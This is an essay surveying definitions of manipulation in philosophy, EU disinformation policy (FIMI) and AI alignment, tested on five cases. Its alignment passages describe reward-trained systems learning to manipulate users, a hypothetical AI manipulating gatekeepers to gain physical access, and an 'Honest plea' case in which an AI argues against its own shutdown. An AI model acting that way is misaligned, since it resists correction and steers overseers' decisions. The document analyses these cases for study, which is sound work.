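# What counts as manipulation: definitions in philosophy, security studies and AI alignment

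## Influence, persuasion and five test cases

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that most writers place between reasoning with them and forcing them. The word comes from the Latin *manus*, "hand", and literally means handling, as when an orthopaedist manipulates a fracture. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first recorded English use of the psychological sense to 1828, and philosophers did not publish papers on its meaning until the 1970s.

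People call many different tactics manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with ten that Irving might try on Tonya after failing to persuade her with reasons. They include charming her, exaggerating the advantages of what he wants, making her feel guilty, making her doubt her own judgement, nagging her, and letting her know that he will sulk if she refuses. Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common, and some doubt that any definition will cover them all.

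### Rational persuasion, deception and coercion

Influence is any effect, intended or not, that one party has on what another believes, wants or does. Manipulation is a kind of influence, and Cohen locates it in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Writers disagree about where the boundary between manipulation and each of these lies.

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by openly offering reasons and evidence that they can weigh. A colleague who shows you the sales figures and argues that the shop should close on Mondays is persuading you rationally, because you can check the figures and reject the argument. But someone who offers good arguments may still be manipulating. Cohen discusses a case that the philosopher Moti Gorin uses. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who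 stands to inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques reflects, accepts them and kills himself. James did not impair his cousin's reasoning, but Cohen and Gorin both call him a manipulator because of his ulterior motive.

An ulterior motive does not always make influence manipulative. In another of Cohen's examples, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He tells her, truthfully, that she would meet useful people there, while hoping that she will bring a friend he wants to see. Cohen does not count this as manipulation. But he thinks David would be manipulating Dina if he raised the subject himself, knowing that she is attracted to him, and gave the same reason with the same hope.

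Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Some philosophers think it can also be accidental, but many, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, prefer the wider word "mislead" for such cases. Deception doesn't require a lie or even a false statement. An academic who books a hotel room as "Dr." tells the truth, but he deceives the staff if he intends them to believe he is a wealthy physician and they do. Someone can also deceive a thief without speaking, by packing a bag as if for a holiday. Keeping someone ignorant is arguably not deception. Hiding the newspaper page that reports a distant earthquake stops the reader from learning about it without giving them a false belief.

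Cohen treats deception and manipulation as overlapping but distinct. A grumpy man who knows the way to the market tells a passer-by "No clue!" to escape a conversation. He has deceived the stranger, but Cohen does not call this manipulation, because the man has no scheme involving the stranger and no interest in how the stranger's mind works. Manipulation can also happen without deception. Someone who wants to jump the queue for a photocopier can ask to go first "because I have to make some copies". This is true but doesn't justify going first, since everyone in the queue has copies to make, yet Cohen cites research in which it worked as well as a real reason.

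Coercion is influence by force or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, in which the victim acts to avoid harm, as when a robber demands "Your money or your life". A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, but the right baseline for comparison is hard to identify. In Robert Nozick's 1969 example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the slave would prefer, and so classed the proposal as a threat.

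Later writers have extended the concept of coercion to cover cases that others would call manipulation. Kiener reports arguments that strong family expectations can coerce a person into donating a kidney, and that mirrors inside shopping trolleys, which researchers in El Paso installed to make shoppers aware of their weight, may be coercive because of the shame they cause. The amount of pressure is not a reliable test of coercion either. Cohen compares a gang member who will beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers a million dollars for them to amuse himself. The money may well be harder to resist, but people normally call only the gang member's demand coercive.

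Defining manipulation as whatever these three concepts leave over would include too much. A smile at the clerk behind a counter or a good suit at a job interview influences people without giving them reasons, yet hardly anyone thinks either is manipulative. Working definitions therefore add a further condition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. The same passage acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

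### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question (which forms of influence are manipulative?) from the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). The answers constrain each other. For example, someone who defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and thinks it is always wrong, must conclude that the smile at the counter is wrong.

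Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, although doing so would answer both questions at once. Allen Wood objects that a moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give us grounds for condemning it, and calling something manipulation does not give us such a fact if the word already means that the influence is wrong.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Some conclude that manipulation always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if he has one that works. Others hold that the presumption against manipulation sometimes doesn't apply at all, as seems to be the case when a playwright manipulates an audience's feelings.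 Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it eases ordinary social life.

Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong. Harm to the target cannot fully explain it, because people object to some manipulation that benefits its target. Many writers appeal to autonomy, a person's control over her own choices. Sarah Buss replies that manipulators do not take the choice away, and typically rely on the target to make it. Writers in the Kantian tradition object that a manipulator treats a person as a device to operate. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation has no special wrongness, and is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

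### Why three fields took up the word

Philosophers came to study manipulation largely through questions about consent. Doctors need a patient's agreement before they operate, and most medical ethicists believe that manipulation can make that agreement invalid, so they have to say what manipulation is. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the first long treatments in a 1986 book on informed consent. Business ethicists had a similar worry about advertising, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called "the manipulation of consumer desire". The debate grew when Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive changes to how a choice is presented that lead people to choose better, such as putting the healthier food in a cafeteria at eye level. Defenders of nudges point out that some food has to go at eye level. The encyclopedia argues that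 the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse choosing it as a means, and gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who is bound to bump into somebody and deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

In March 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, EU leaders called for a plan against Russian disinformation campaigns, and the task fell to the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). The European Commission's 2018 definition of disinformation covered verifiably false or misleading information that someone spreads for profit or to mislead the public. As *The EU's FIMI Turn* (Proto, Lamoso-González and Bouza García, 2025) points out, a rival state can also build a hostile narrative from correct facts, which this definition did not cover. The EEAS's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021)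 therefore proposed the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) for coordinated manipulative activity by foreign actors or their proxies. It directed attention to conduct such as running fake accounts, forging letters and harassing critics, and objected that such conduct gives "a distorted impression of public opinion and of reality". *The EU's FIMI Turn* adds a less flattering explanation, that a term restricted to foreigners also suited a service whose mandate is foreign affairs.

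Alignment researchers, who try to build AI systems that do what people want, encountered the problem of manipulation in how those systems are trained. In training by reward, a developer chooses a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and a program adjusts the system over many trials to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score often depends on a human reaction, such as a click, time spent watching or a rating. A system can therefore raise its score either by serving people better or by changing them so that they react more favourably. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender, the software that picks what a user sees next. If it is trained to keep users engaged, its best policy may be to draw them into a long video series that they keep watching only because they have already spent so many hours on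 it. The recommender can learn to do this without anyone at the company planning it.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe the underlying mistake with a phrase from 1975, "rewarding A, while hoping for B". The problem remains even when people judge the system's behaviour directly. In the method they outline, people assess samples of what the system does, a second model learns to predict their assessments, and its predictions become the score. The developer still rewards approval while hoping for help. Bengio and colleagues warn that this kind of training may reward models for manipulating their users.

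An AI is misaligned if it pursues a goal its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is harm that a person does using an AI as a tool, for instance by having it write propaganda. Carroll and colleagues consider misuse important but set it aside because they want to know what a system may learn to do without anyone intending it. The two can look alike from outside, since the same message might come from a swindler's instructions or from a flaw in training. The remedies differ because a developer can refuse service to the swindler, but the flaw stays in the system whoever is using it.

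Overseers, the people with the authority to correct, retrain or shut down an AI, are especially important when the AI is misaligned, because it could gain by influencing their decisions. Kenton and colleagues saw a risk that even a system that could only produce text would, if sufficiently intelligent, manipulate its human gatekeepers into connecting it to physical machinery. Researchers therefore want an AI to be corrigible, meaning disposed to let its overseers correct or shut it down without resisting or steering their decision.

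### Five cases

Each field defines manipulation to suit the problem that prompted the definition, so the definitions are hard to compare in the abstract. The five cases below allow them to be compared on the same examples. The cases separate features that often occur together, such as falsehood, bad intentions and harm to the target. They also differ in covertness, or how hidden the influence is. A person may hide the mechanism by which the influence works, the intention behind it or the sponsor who pays for it, and may be open about one of these while concealing another.

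1. *Guilt trip.* A friend wants a favour that you have declined, and openly nags and sulks. After some days of this you agree.

2. *Amplified truth.* A foreign state finds a true news story that suits its interests. It spreads the story through hundreds of fake accounts that pose as unconnected citizens.

3. *Drifting feed.* A company trains a recommender on its users' clicks. Over time the recommender changes what those users like, though nobody meant it to.

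4. *Honest plea.* An AI gives its overseer arguments against shutting it down, all of them true, sound and open. It does so because staying on serves its goal.

5. *Surgeon's frame.* A surgeon wants to steer a patient to the operation that is in fact best for her. He tells her that 90% of patients survive it, and not that 10% die.

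## Philosophy: influence that bypasses reason or stays hidden

Many philosophers start from the idea that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Rational persuasion gives people reasons to weigh, so it is natural to suppose that manipulation avoids that weighing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers who say this often leave unclear whether they are defining manipulation or only describing it. As a definition, the idea has several versions, most of them proposed because a simpler one missed obvious cases.

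### Literal bypassing

Taken literally, bypassing reason means influencing a choice without engaging the target's deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising, in which the message "Drink Coke" appears too briefly for you to notice, and you buy a Coke without having considered whether to. Popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning, but these techniques would be clear cases of manipulation if they worked as people imagine.

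*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) recounts two purer examples of influence that bypasses reason, both invented by philosophers. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who determines another man's choices by controlling what happens in that man's brain. Alfred Mele imagined a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash an academic named Beth into wanting to work harder. In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means wholesale reprogramming of this kind.

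Eric Cave distinguished a person's conscious "concerns" from motives she is unaware of, and defined "motive manipulation" as influence that works by engaging the unconscious motives. For example, an advertiser might play on a fear that the buyer does not know she has. Cave did not claim that all manipulation works this way.

Manipulation doesn't have to bypass reason completely. None of Irving's ten tactics for getting his way with Tonya bypasses her deliberation completely. In Gorin's political example, Jones is running for president of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture at his rallies, though he doubts that God exists, and some voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Gorin thinks it plausible that Jones has manipulated these voters, yet Jones's plan depends on their ability to draw the inference he wants. A definition that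 requires literal bypassing also misses the Guilt trip, because you agreed to the favour after weighing it against more days of sulking.

### Hidden influence

A weaker version requires only that the influence bypass the target's conscious reasoning, as it does when she does not notice it. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware characterised manipulation as covert influence, where the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler made a more cautious claim in 2005. He thought that manipulation occurs if a chain of events changes a person's behaviour only because she is unaware of the chain, but that it can occur in other ways too.

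Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) gave an especially influential version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They defined manipulation as "hidden influence", meaning that the manipulator influences someone's decision-making "intentionally and covertly", by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. The vulnerability may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or specific to one person, such as money trouble.

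Nudges show how these conditions work together. Susser and colleagues do not consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it is in plain view and helps people make better-informed decisions. They think putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, because it works outside the customer's awareness and uses a bias. Targeting can also make an advertisement manipulative. They see little danger of manipulation when a health website shows visitors a doctor's contact details, but they would condemn a psychiatrist for targeting advertisements at people suspected of having depression at the times of day when they were likely to feel worst.

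Surgeon's frame counts as manipulation on this definition because the mechanism is hidden. The patient hears the figure and knows that the surgeon is advising her, but she does not realise that "90% survive" moves her more than "10% die" would. Amplified truth also counts, because the fake accounts hide both the sponsor and the reason the story seems so important, which is that the reader believes many fellow citizens independently care about it. Drifting feed does not count, because nobody intended to change what the users like.

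Hiddenness also helps to separate manipulation from coercion. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* explains this advantage well, although it rejects the hidden-influence view. If a manipulator controls his target openly and she goes along willingly, it is hard to say what he has done wrong; if she goes along unwillingly, he seems to be coercing her. Hidden influence avoids this problem because it can steer a person who still acts willingly. But the argument is too quick to treat all unwilling action as coerced, since people often do things reluctantly without being forced.

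Guilt trips are the most obvious counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she can clearly see what he is doing. Gorin describes a more malicious case, in which a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. He doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse. She relapses and loses the promotion.

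Klenk uses the example of Marianne, a moderate Republican, to answer a possible objection that emotional influence is always partly hidden because people do not fully grasp how their own feelings move them. Marianne believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up hostility between groups, and she knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away resenting the Left.

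Susser and colleagues anticipated such examples and suspected that in most of them the manipulator tries and fails to hide the strategy. On their view, someone who often tries this is manipulative, but strictly speaking has manipulated a person only if that person remained unaware of the influence, since people who know about an influence can take account of it like any other consideration. This may be right about a clumsy flatterer, but it is less convincing about the Guilt trip, where your friend sulked openly and got the favour anyway.

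Klenk also has an objection that does not depend on examples. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated her if she sees through him. Klenk finds it odd that what the salesman did should depend on what the buyer noticed. He also worries that the view makes victims responsible for staying alert, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. But deception depends on the target in the same way, since a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone, and we do not usually blame people for believing lies. The counterexamples are a stronger objection. Wood said that he found manipulation without deception "more appalling than reassuring", a reaction that would be hard to understand if all manipulation were hidden.

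### Hidden intentions

Perhaps influence can be manipulative even if the target notices it, as long as she does not know its purpose. Radim Belohrad wrote in 2019 that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". This fits Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who poses as Othello's friend while planning his ruin. It also fits a salesman who exaggerates a product's merits, since the exaggeration works best on a customer who thinks the advice is impartial.

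Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, reconstructs Belohrad's argument that all manipulation is deception. According to the argument, all manipulators are less than transparent about their intentions, and this deceives the target by giving them a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind.

Cohen rejects both premises. Against the first, he describes a mother who reminds her daughter how hard it was to bring her up and asks how she can now do something her mother dislikes. The matter is trivial and none of the mother's business. The daughter recognizes the tactic and admits that it works on her anyway. In another of his examples, a couple are discussing whether to take the family camping, and one of them calls out to ask the children who wants to go. The children cheer, and the reluctant parent gives in to avoid disappointing them. The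 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intention is obvious.

Belohrad accepted that a victim may see through a manipulator, but replied that the important question was whether the manipulator could state her intention openly. Cohen answers that this is the wrong test, because a mother who merely announced that she could make her daughter feel guilty would not yet have done anything to make her feel it. He also points out that an influence can sometimes work even when it is fully explained. There is growing evidence, for example, that placebos help patients whose doctors have told them the pills are placebos. This example is less useful than the mother, because it is doubtful whether a doctor who explains everything is manipulating the patient at all.

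Belohrad's other defence was to classify transparent cases as coercion. Cohen uses open seduction to show that this has strange results. People who act under coercion are not normally to blame, so an adulterer could escape blame by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to charm doctors into prescribing their products. The doctors know exactly what the representatives want, and the charm works, but it would be absurd to say that the representatives coerce them. Knowing about an influence also usually gives a person more control over her response to it, so if seducing someone openly were coercion, seducing her secretly would be worse coercion.

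The second premise does not distinguish deceiving people from keeping them ignorant. A customer need not tell a shopkeeper why he wants to buy something, and Cohen argues that a manipulator can likewise hide an intention without deceiving anyone.

Gregory Whitfield's *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022) offers a less demanding definition, meant to cover in a single concept the ways political actors interfere with people without coercing them. Its examples include a lobbying group that prints its marketing to look like utility bills, and callers who falsely tell minority voters that their polling places have closed. On this definition, manipulation is intentionally trying to make someone want, intend or do something different from what the manipulator takes the target's will to be, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions. Because an attempt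 is enough, a scheme still counts as manipulation if the target sees through it. The definition still has trouble with the nagging teenager, because nagging seems to work even when the person doing it can't plausibly deny wanting something.

Honest plea doesn't specify whether the AI tells its overseer why it wants to keep running. On these accounts, the AI manipulates her if it hides its intention by letting her think its advice is disinterested, but not if it says that it wants to keep running because this serves its goal, even if it uses exactly the same arguments.

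### Non-rational influence and the dilemma

What makes an influence manipulative may be its effect on a person's reasoning, rather than whether it is hidden. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one version of this view, a manipulator introduces non-rational influences into deliberation. The target still deliberates, and may know what is going on, but something other than reasons affects the result. Under this definition, guilt trips and nagging count as manipulation, as does the surgeon's choice of words.

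In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein similarly describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He says that this account captures many cases, but that no single definition exists.

People influence each other non-rationally all the time without manipulating anyone, which is a problem for definitions based on bypassing reason. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, but it is not obviously manipulative. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks you to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview gives the panel little evidence of what he is like on other days. Calling all of this manipulation, and some manipulation harmless, would not help much, because we would still need to know what distinguishes the harmless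 kind, which is much the same question.

These results add up to a dilemma for anyone who wants to define manipulation as bypassing reason:

1. The definition has to specify what counts as bypassing.
2. On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason only if it does not pass through deliberation, or at least conscious deliberation. Guilt trips and peer pressure then do not count as manipulation, though they seem to be clear cases of it.
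3. On a loose reading, any non-rational influence bypasses reason. Graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview then count as manipulation, though they do not seem to be.
4. We could avoid some of these results by allowing that an appeal to a fitting emotion is a way of giving someone a reason. But then we have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question that the definition was supposed to answer.
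5. So none of these readings gives a satisfactory definition.

Each step is open to challenge. Susser and colleagues in effect reject the second, by denying that an open guilt trip strictly manipulates anyone. Cohen, who thinks much manipulation is harmless, would be less troubled by the third. The fourth is perhaps the weakest, because we can often tell whether an emotion is fitting without a theory of manipulation. Fear of lung disease fits the facts about smoking, and guilt fits having wronged someone. This suggests that we should ask, as trickery accounts do, whether an influence leaves the target with a faulty emotion or belief. But that test would not explain why the suit is innocent, since a good impression based on one day's clothes is not well founded either.

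### Influence that makes reasoning worse

Another solution is to define manipulation by how the influence affects the target's reasoning, instead of by whether it bypasses that reasoning. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". By this definition, a smoking warning that makes people take a real danger seriously is not manipulative, but a politician who frightens people until they cannot think clearly about a security bill is manipulating them.

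It is hard to specify what it means to make deliberation worse. Gorin tries several possibilities under the heading of "subverting" reason. The simplest is active interference, in which the manipulator produces a state of mind that stops the target from reasoning properly. For example, you are on your way to the theatre with someone who agreed grudgingly to come. Halfway there, they deliberately trigger your compulsion to check the stove, and you turn back and miss the play.

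But a manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness. Gorin imagines a Dr Rasmussin, whose ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that does not threaten her life. He thinks the treatment futile, because she is unlikely to live more than six months and someone else could benefit from it. He does not intend to provide it, but he does not want to hurt her by saying so. He therefore tells her that 10% of patients do not survive, rather than that 90% do, and she decides to refuse. This reverses the framing used in Surgeon. The doctor relies on an ordinary bias to produce a decision that she would not otherwise have made, given how much she values treatment. He does this without putting her into any state that prevents her from thinking.

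Gorin therefore considers a broader definition, on which a manipulator stops the target's rational capacities from performing their function of helping her achieve her own ends. That covers Dr Rasmussin, but not a doctor who uses the same technique to help a severely depressed patient make the choice she would endorse when well, because the framing serves the patient's ends when her own reasoning is failing to. Surgeon's frame raises the same difficulty. The way a figure is worded is no reason to have an operation, so the wording has arguably made the patient's reasoning worse, but it has not made her decision worse, because the operation is in fact best for her.

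In a still harder case, James gives his cousin Jacques good arguments for atheism, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. James does not interfere with Jacques's thinking or exploit any bias, and Jacques's conclusion follows from what he believes. Gorin infers that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons or sound arguments. If he is right, any definition that requires damage to the target's reasoning is incomplete.

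The example is extreme, but people often use true reasons selectively. In "rational manipulation", as Breakey defines it in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, one person tries to persuade another of something he believes to be true and justified. He knows of a correct piece of information that she might take as important evidence against it, but deliberately leaves it out because he fears it would mislead her. She has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Everything she hears is true, and the conclusion may be too, but he has decided which evidence she gets to weigh.

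In 2018 Gorin proposed that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and added that the target's own rationality may be unharmed. On a natural reading, the fault then lies with the manipulator rather than the target. Jacques responded to the arguments, but James chose them because they would lead to an inheritance, and would presumably have chosen bad ones if those had worked better. The AI in Honest plea seems to be at fault in the same way if it would have argued against being shut down regardless of the merits. But a defence lawyer also argues for a conclusion fixed in advance, and we do not usually accuse her of manipulating the jury merely for doing so. The jury knows what her job is, which suggests that openness about intentions may matter after all.

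Massimo Renzo goes further, arguing in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* that manipulators use the target's reason rather than bypass it. He defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo bases this definition on a prior account of how a well-functioning autonomous agent should make decisions.

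Iago, for example, drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious and leaves him to draw the conclusion. The plan would not work on someone who could not reason from evidence. Likewise, the mother in Cohen's example can exploit her daughter's guilt only because the daughter cares about what she owes her parents. Renzo's definition therefore avoids the strict side of the dilemma, since it does not require manipulation to bypass deliberation. It also avoids at least part of the loose side, because a smoking warning can help people respond to a reason they already have. It gives a clear answer in Surgeon's frame, where the patient does what she has reason to do, but partly because of the wording, and so for the wrong reason.

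However, the definition depends on what we mean by a person's reasons, and philosophers recognise many kinds. Jacques had a reason to die given what he believed, but perhaps not given what he ought to have believed. Whether James made him fall short depends on which kind of reason we mean. The Guilt trip raises a different question, about moral and self-interested reasons. If you really did owe your friend the favour, the guilt may have helped you respond to moral reasons, but if only self-interested reasons count, it led you to act against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that accounts of this type are difficult to evaluate until their defenders say which reasons they have in mind.

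### Does manipulation undermine autonomy?

These definitions fit the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on their motives, an influence they do not notice will escape that reflection. Susser and colleagues develop this argument with two conditions that philosophers often place on autonomy. An autonomous person must be competent, meaning able to think through her options, form intentions and act on them. Her values and goals must also be authentic, meaning she would endorse them as her own on reflection. Hidden influence can interfere with both by leading people to pursue ends they have not chosen or to act for reasons that are not really theirs.

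In their view, manipulation therefore harms people even when it also benefits them. They imagine a person who has struggled all his life with a bad habit and wakes up one day to find it gone. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious because he would not understand why he had changed. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify this harm. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) also appeals to autonomy, but separately objects on welfare grounds that manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake.

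Some manipulation seems to support autonomy. Suppose Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. A defender of the autonomy view could say that Irving did nothing wrong. Yet it would surely have been better if he had found an honest way to help, which suggests that the manipulation still counted against what he did. The defender could explain this by saying that Irving reduced Tonya's autonomy for a moment but increased it overall. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

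Sarah Buss made a more fundamental objection in 2005, arguing that our duty not to manipulate or deceive one another has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She pointed out that manipulators rely on the target to choose, and she denied that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to let others manipulate her. She argued that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and that some of it is valuable. Her main example was romantic love, which people often, and perhaps necessarily, cultivate by behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative.

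One reply is that autonomy involves more than making a choice. People who act on false information or under heavy pressure are less able to achieve the ends they have chosen for themselves, and this reasonably counts as a loss of autonomy. A defender of the autonomy view can also say that a little romantic manipulation is not wrong if an autonomous person would agree to it, so the view does not have to explain what is wrong with it.

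The first reply is persuasive about Othello, who destroys what he loves because he believes a lie, but less so about Jacques, who was under no pressure and accepted good arguments after reflecting on them. A richer conception of autonomy therefore answers part of Buss's objection but does not show that every manipulator undermines autonomy. Cohen goes further in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, arguing that some manipulation does not disrespect autonomy, just as some involves no deception and some no exploitation, and that manipulation as such therefore does not count against an act.

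Renzo can accept Buss's observation that manipulators rely on the target's choice, because he thinks this reliance is what makes manipulation objectionable. Kant held that we must never treat a person's humanity merely as a means, and he thought humanity centrally involves the capacity to reason and choose. A manipulator needs that capacity and uses it for his own ends, whereas a robber who knocks you down to take your wallet doesn't need it. Renzo thinks this is true even of Irving, who wants only to help Tonya do what she has already decided to do. Irving has made her success his own end and is imposing it on her, when he should have left her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

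## Philosophy: trickery, pressure and doubts about any definition

Many philosophers deny that manipulation has to bypass reason, and some start instead from the methods manipulators use. Some philosophers define manipulation as a kind of trickery, such as Iago's lies, hints and planted evidence. Others describe it as a kind of pressure, as when a teenager nags for a phone, using no tricks but making it unpleasant to refuse.

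### Trickery

Robert Goodin's 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics* defined manipulation as power that works deceptively and against the target's "putative will", which is what the target would have decided without the interference. Iago meets both conditions, since he deceives Othello about Desdemona, and Othello would not have killed her if Iago had left him alone. But not all manipulation seems to involve deception. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses a television advertisement from the 1964 American election. In it, a small child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb goes off, and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the advertisement as manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

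Later writers kept the idea of a trick without requiring a false belief. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. The manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad one may suit him as well as a good one. Keith Dowding argued that, to avoid manipulation, persuaders should appeal only to reasons they accept themselves and to emotions they feel on the same grounds. A politician breaks this rule if he fears immigration because new citizens might vote for his opponents, but frightens voters by talking about immigrant crime.

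Noggle had given a broader version in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He proposed that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. He defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these ideals. Iago does this to Othello by giving him a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion and a jealousy out of proportion to the evidence. Deception is then the special case in which the faulty state is a belief.

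This definition avoids some of the problems that non-rational influence poses for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. Suppose a friend describes starving children so vividly that you feel as sad about them as you should. She has improved your response to the facts without giving you an argument, which Noggle calls "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation.

*You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a draft of an article Barnhill published in 2014, tests Noggle's definition on pairs of similar cases. Baking cookies before showing buyers round your house manipulates them, because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house, but putting fresh cookies in a bakery window does not, because the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie. A father who makes his daughter feel excessive guilt about a holiday manipulates her, but a father who makes her feel guilty about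 embezzling from her employer does not.

Barnhill still found the definition too broad. A father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her more agreeable impairs her judgement, but Barnhill would not call this manipulation, so she required the influence to act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions. She also excluded plain lies and intimidation, though she admitted that she could find no principled way to do so. Her last change concerned self-interest. In one invented scene, Dick Cheney wins George W. Bush over to an invasion by flattering his self-image as a tough man. In another, Karl Rove tells Bush that the same decision will help him get re-elected. Both lead Bush to decide badly, but Barnhill thinks only Cheney manipulates him. She concluded that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are unlikely to be in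 the circumstances.

The definition includes the word "typically" because manipulation can also benefit its target, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. The definition fits Barnhill's cases well, but it needed so many adjustments that it may not explain them.

Cohen objects that a manipulator need not cause any fault in the target's mental states. In one example, Gabby has no preference between options A and D, and Daphne badly wants her to choose D. Daphne gives her sensible arguments for B, then for moving from B to C, and later for moving from C to D. Each step is reasonable and Gabby is content with the result, but she never notices she is following Daphne's plan. In another example, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money, in front of his children. The father gives,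 in keeping with his own values. Cohen thinks Daphne and the beggar both manipulate their targets. Daphne's scheme is the more convincing example, because the beggar chooses his moment much as a charity does when it collects outside expensive shops at Christmas.

The trickery account gives clear answers in two of the five cases. Amplified truth counts as manipulation because readers come to believe falsely that many unconnected citizens care about the story. Honest plea does not, as long as the AI's arguments leave its overseer with accurate beliefs and fitting concerns. Surgeon's frame is harder to judge because the answer depends on the patient's state of mind beforehand. If she was too frightened of a safe operation, the wording may have corrected her fear, but if she was already calm, it may have made her overconfident.

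### Faulty by whose standard?

Mills and Noggle, in his early work, judged faults by the influencer's own standard. On their view, manipulating people means trying to give them reasons or mental states that you consider faulty. Jason Hanna and Sunstein instead require the fault to be real. Two variations on *Othello* show the difference. If Desdemona had been unfaithful without Iago knowing, he would have given Othello a true belief while trying to give him a false one. If Iago had sincerely believed in an affair that never happened, and thought Othello's rage appropriate, he would have given Othello a false belief while trying to tell him the truth.

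The influencer's standard seems to give better answers here. Iago's scheming would be just as manipulative if he happened to be right, and a sincere Iago seems more mistaken than manipulative. Lying also depends on what the speaker believes, and Noggle modelled his account partly on lying. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

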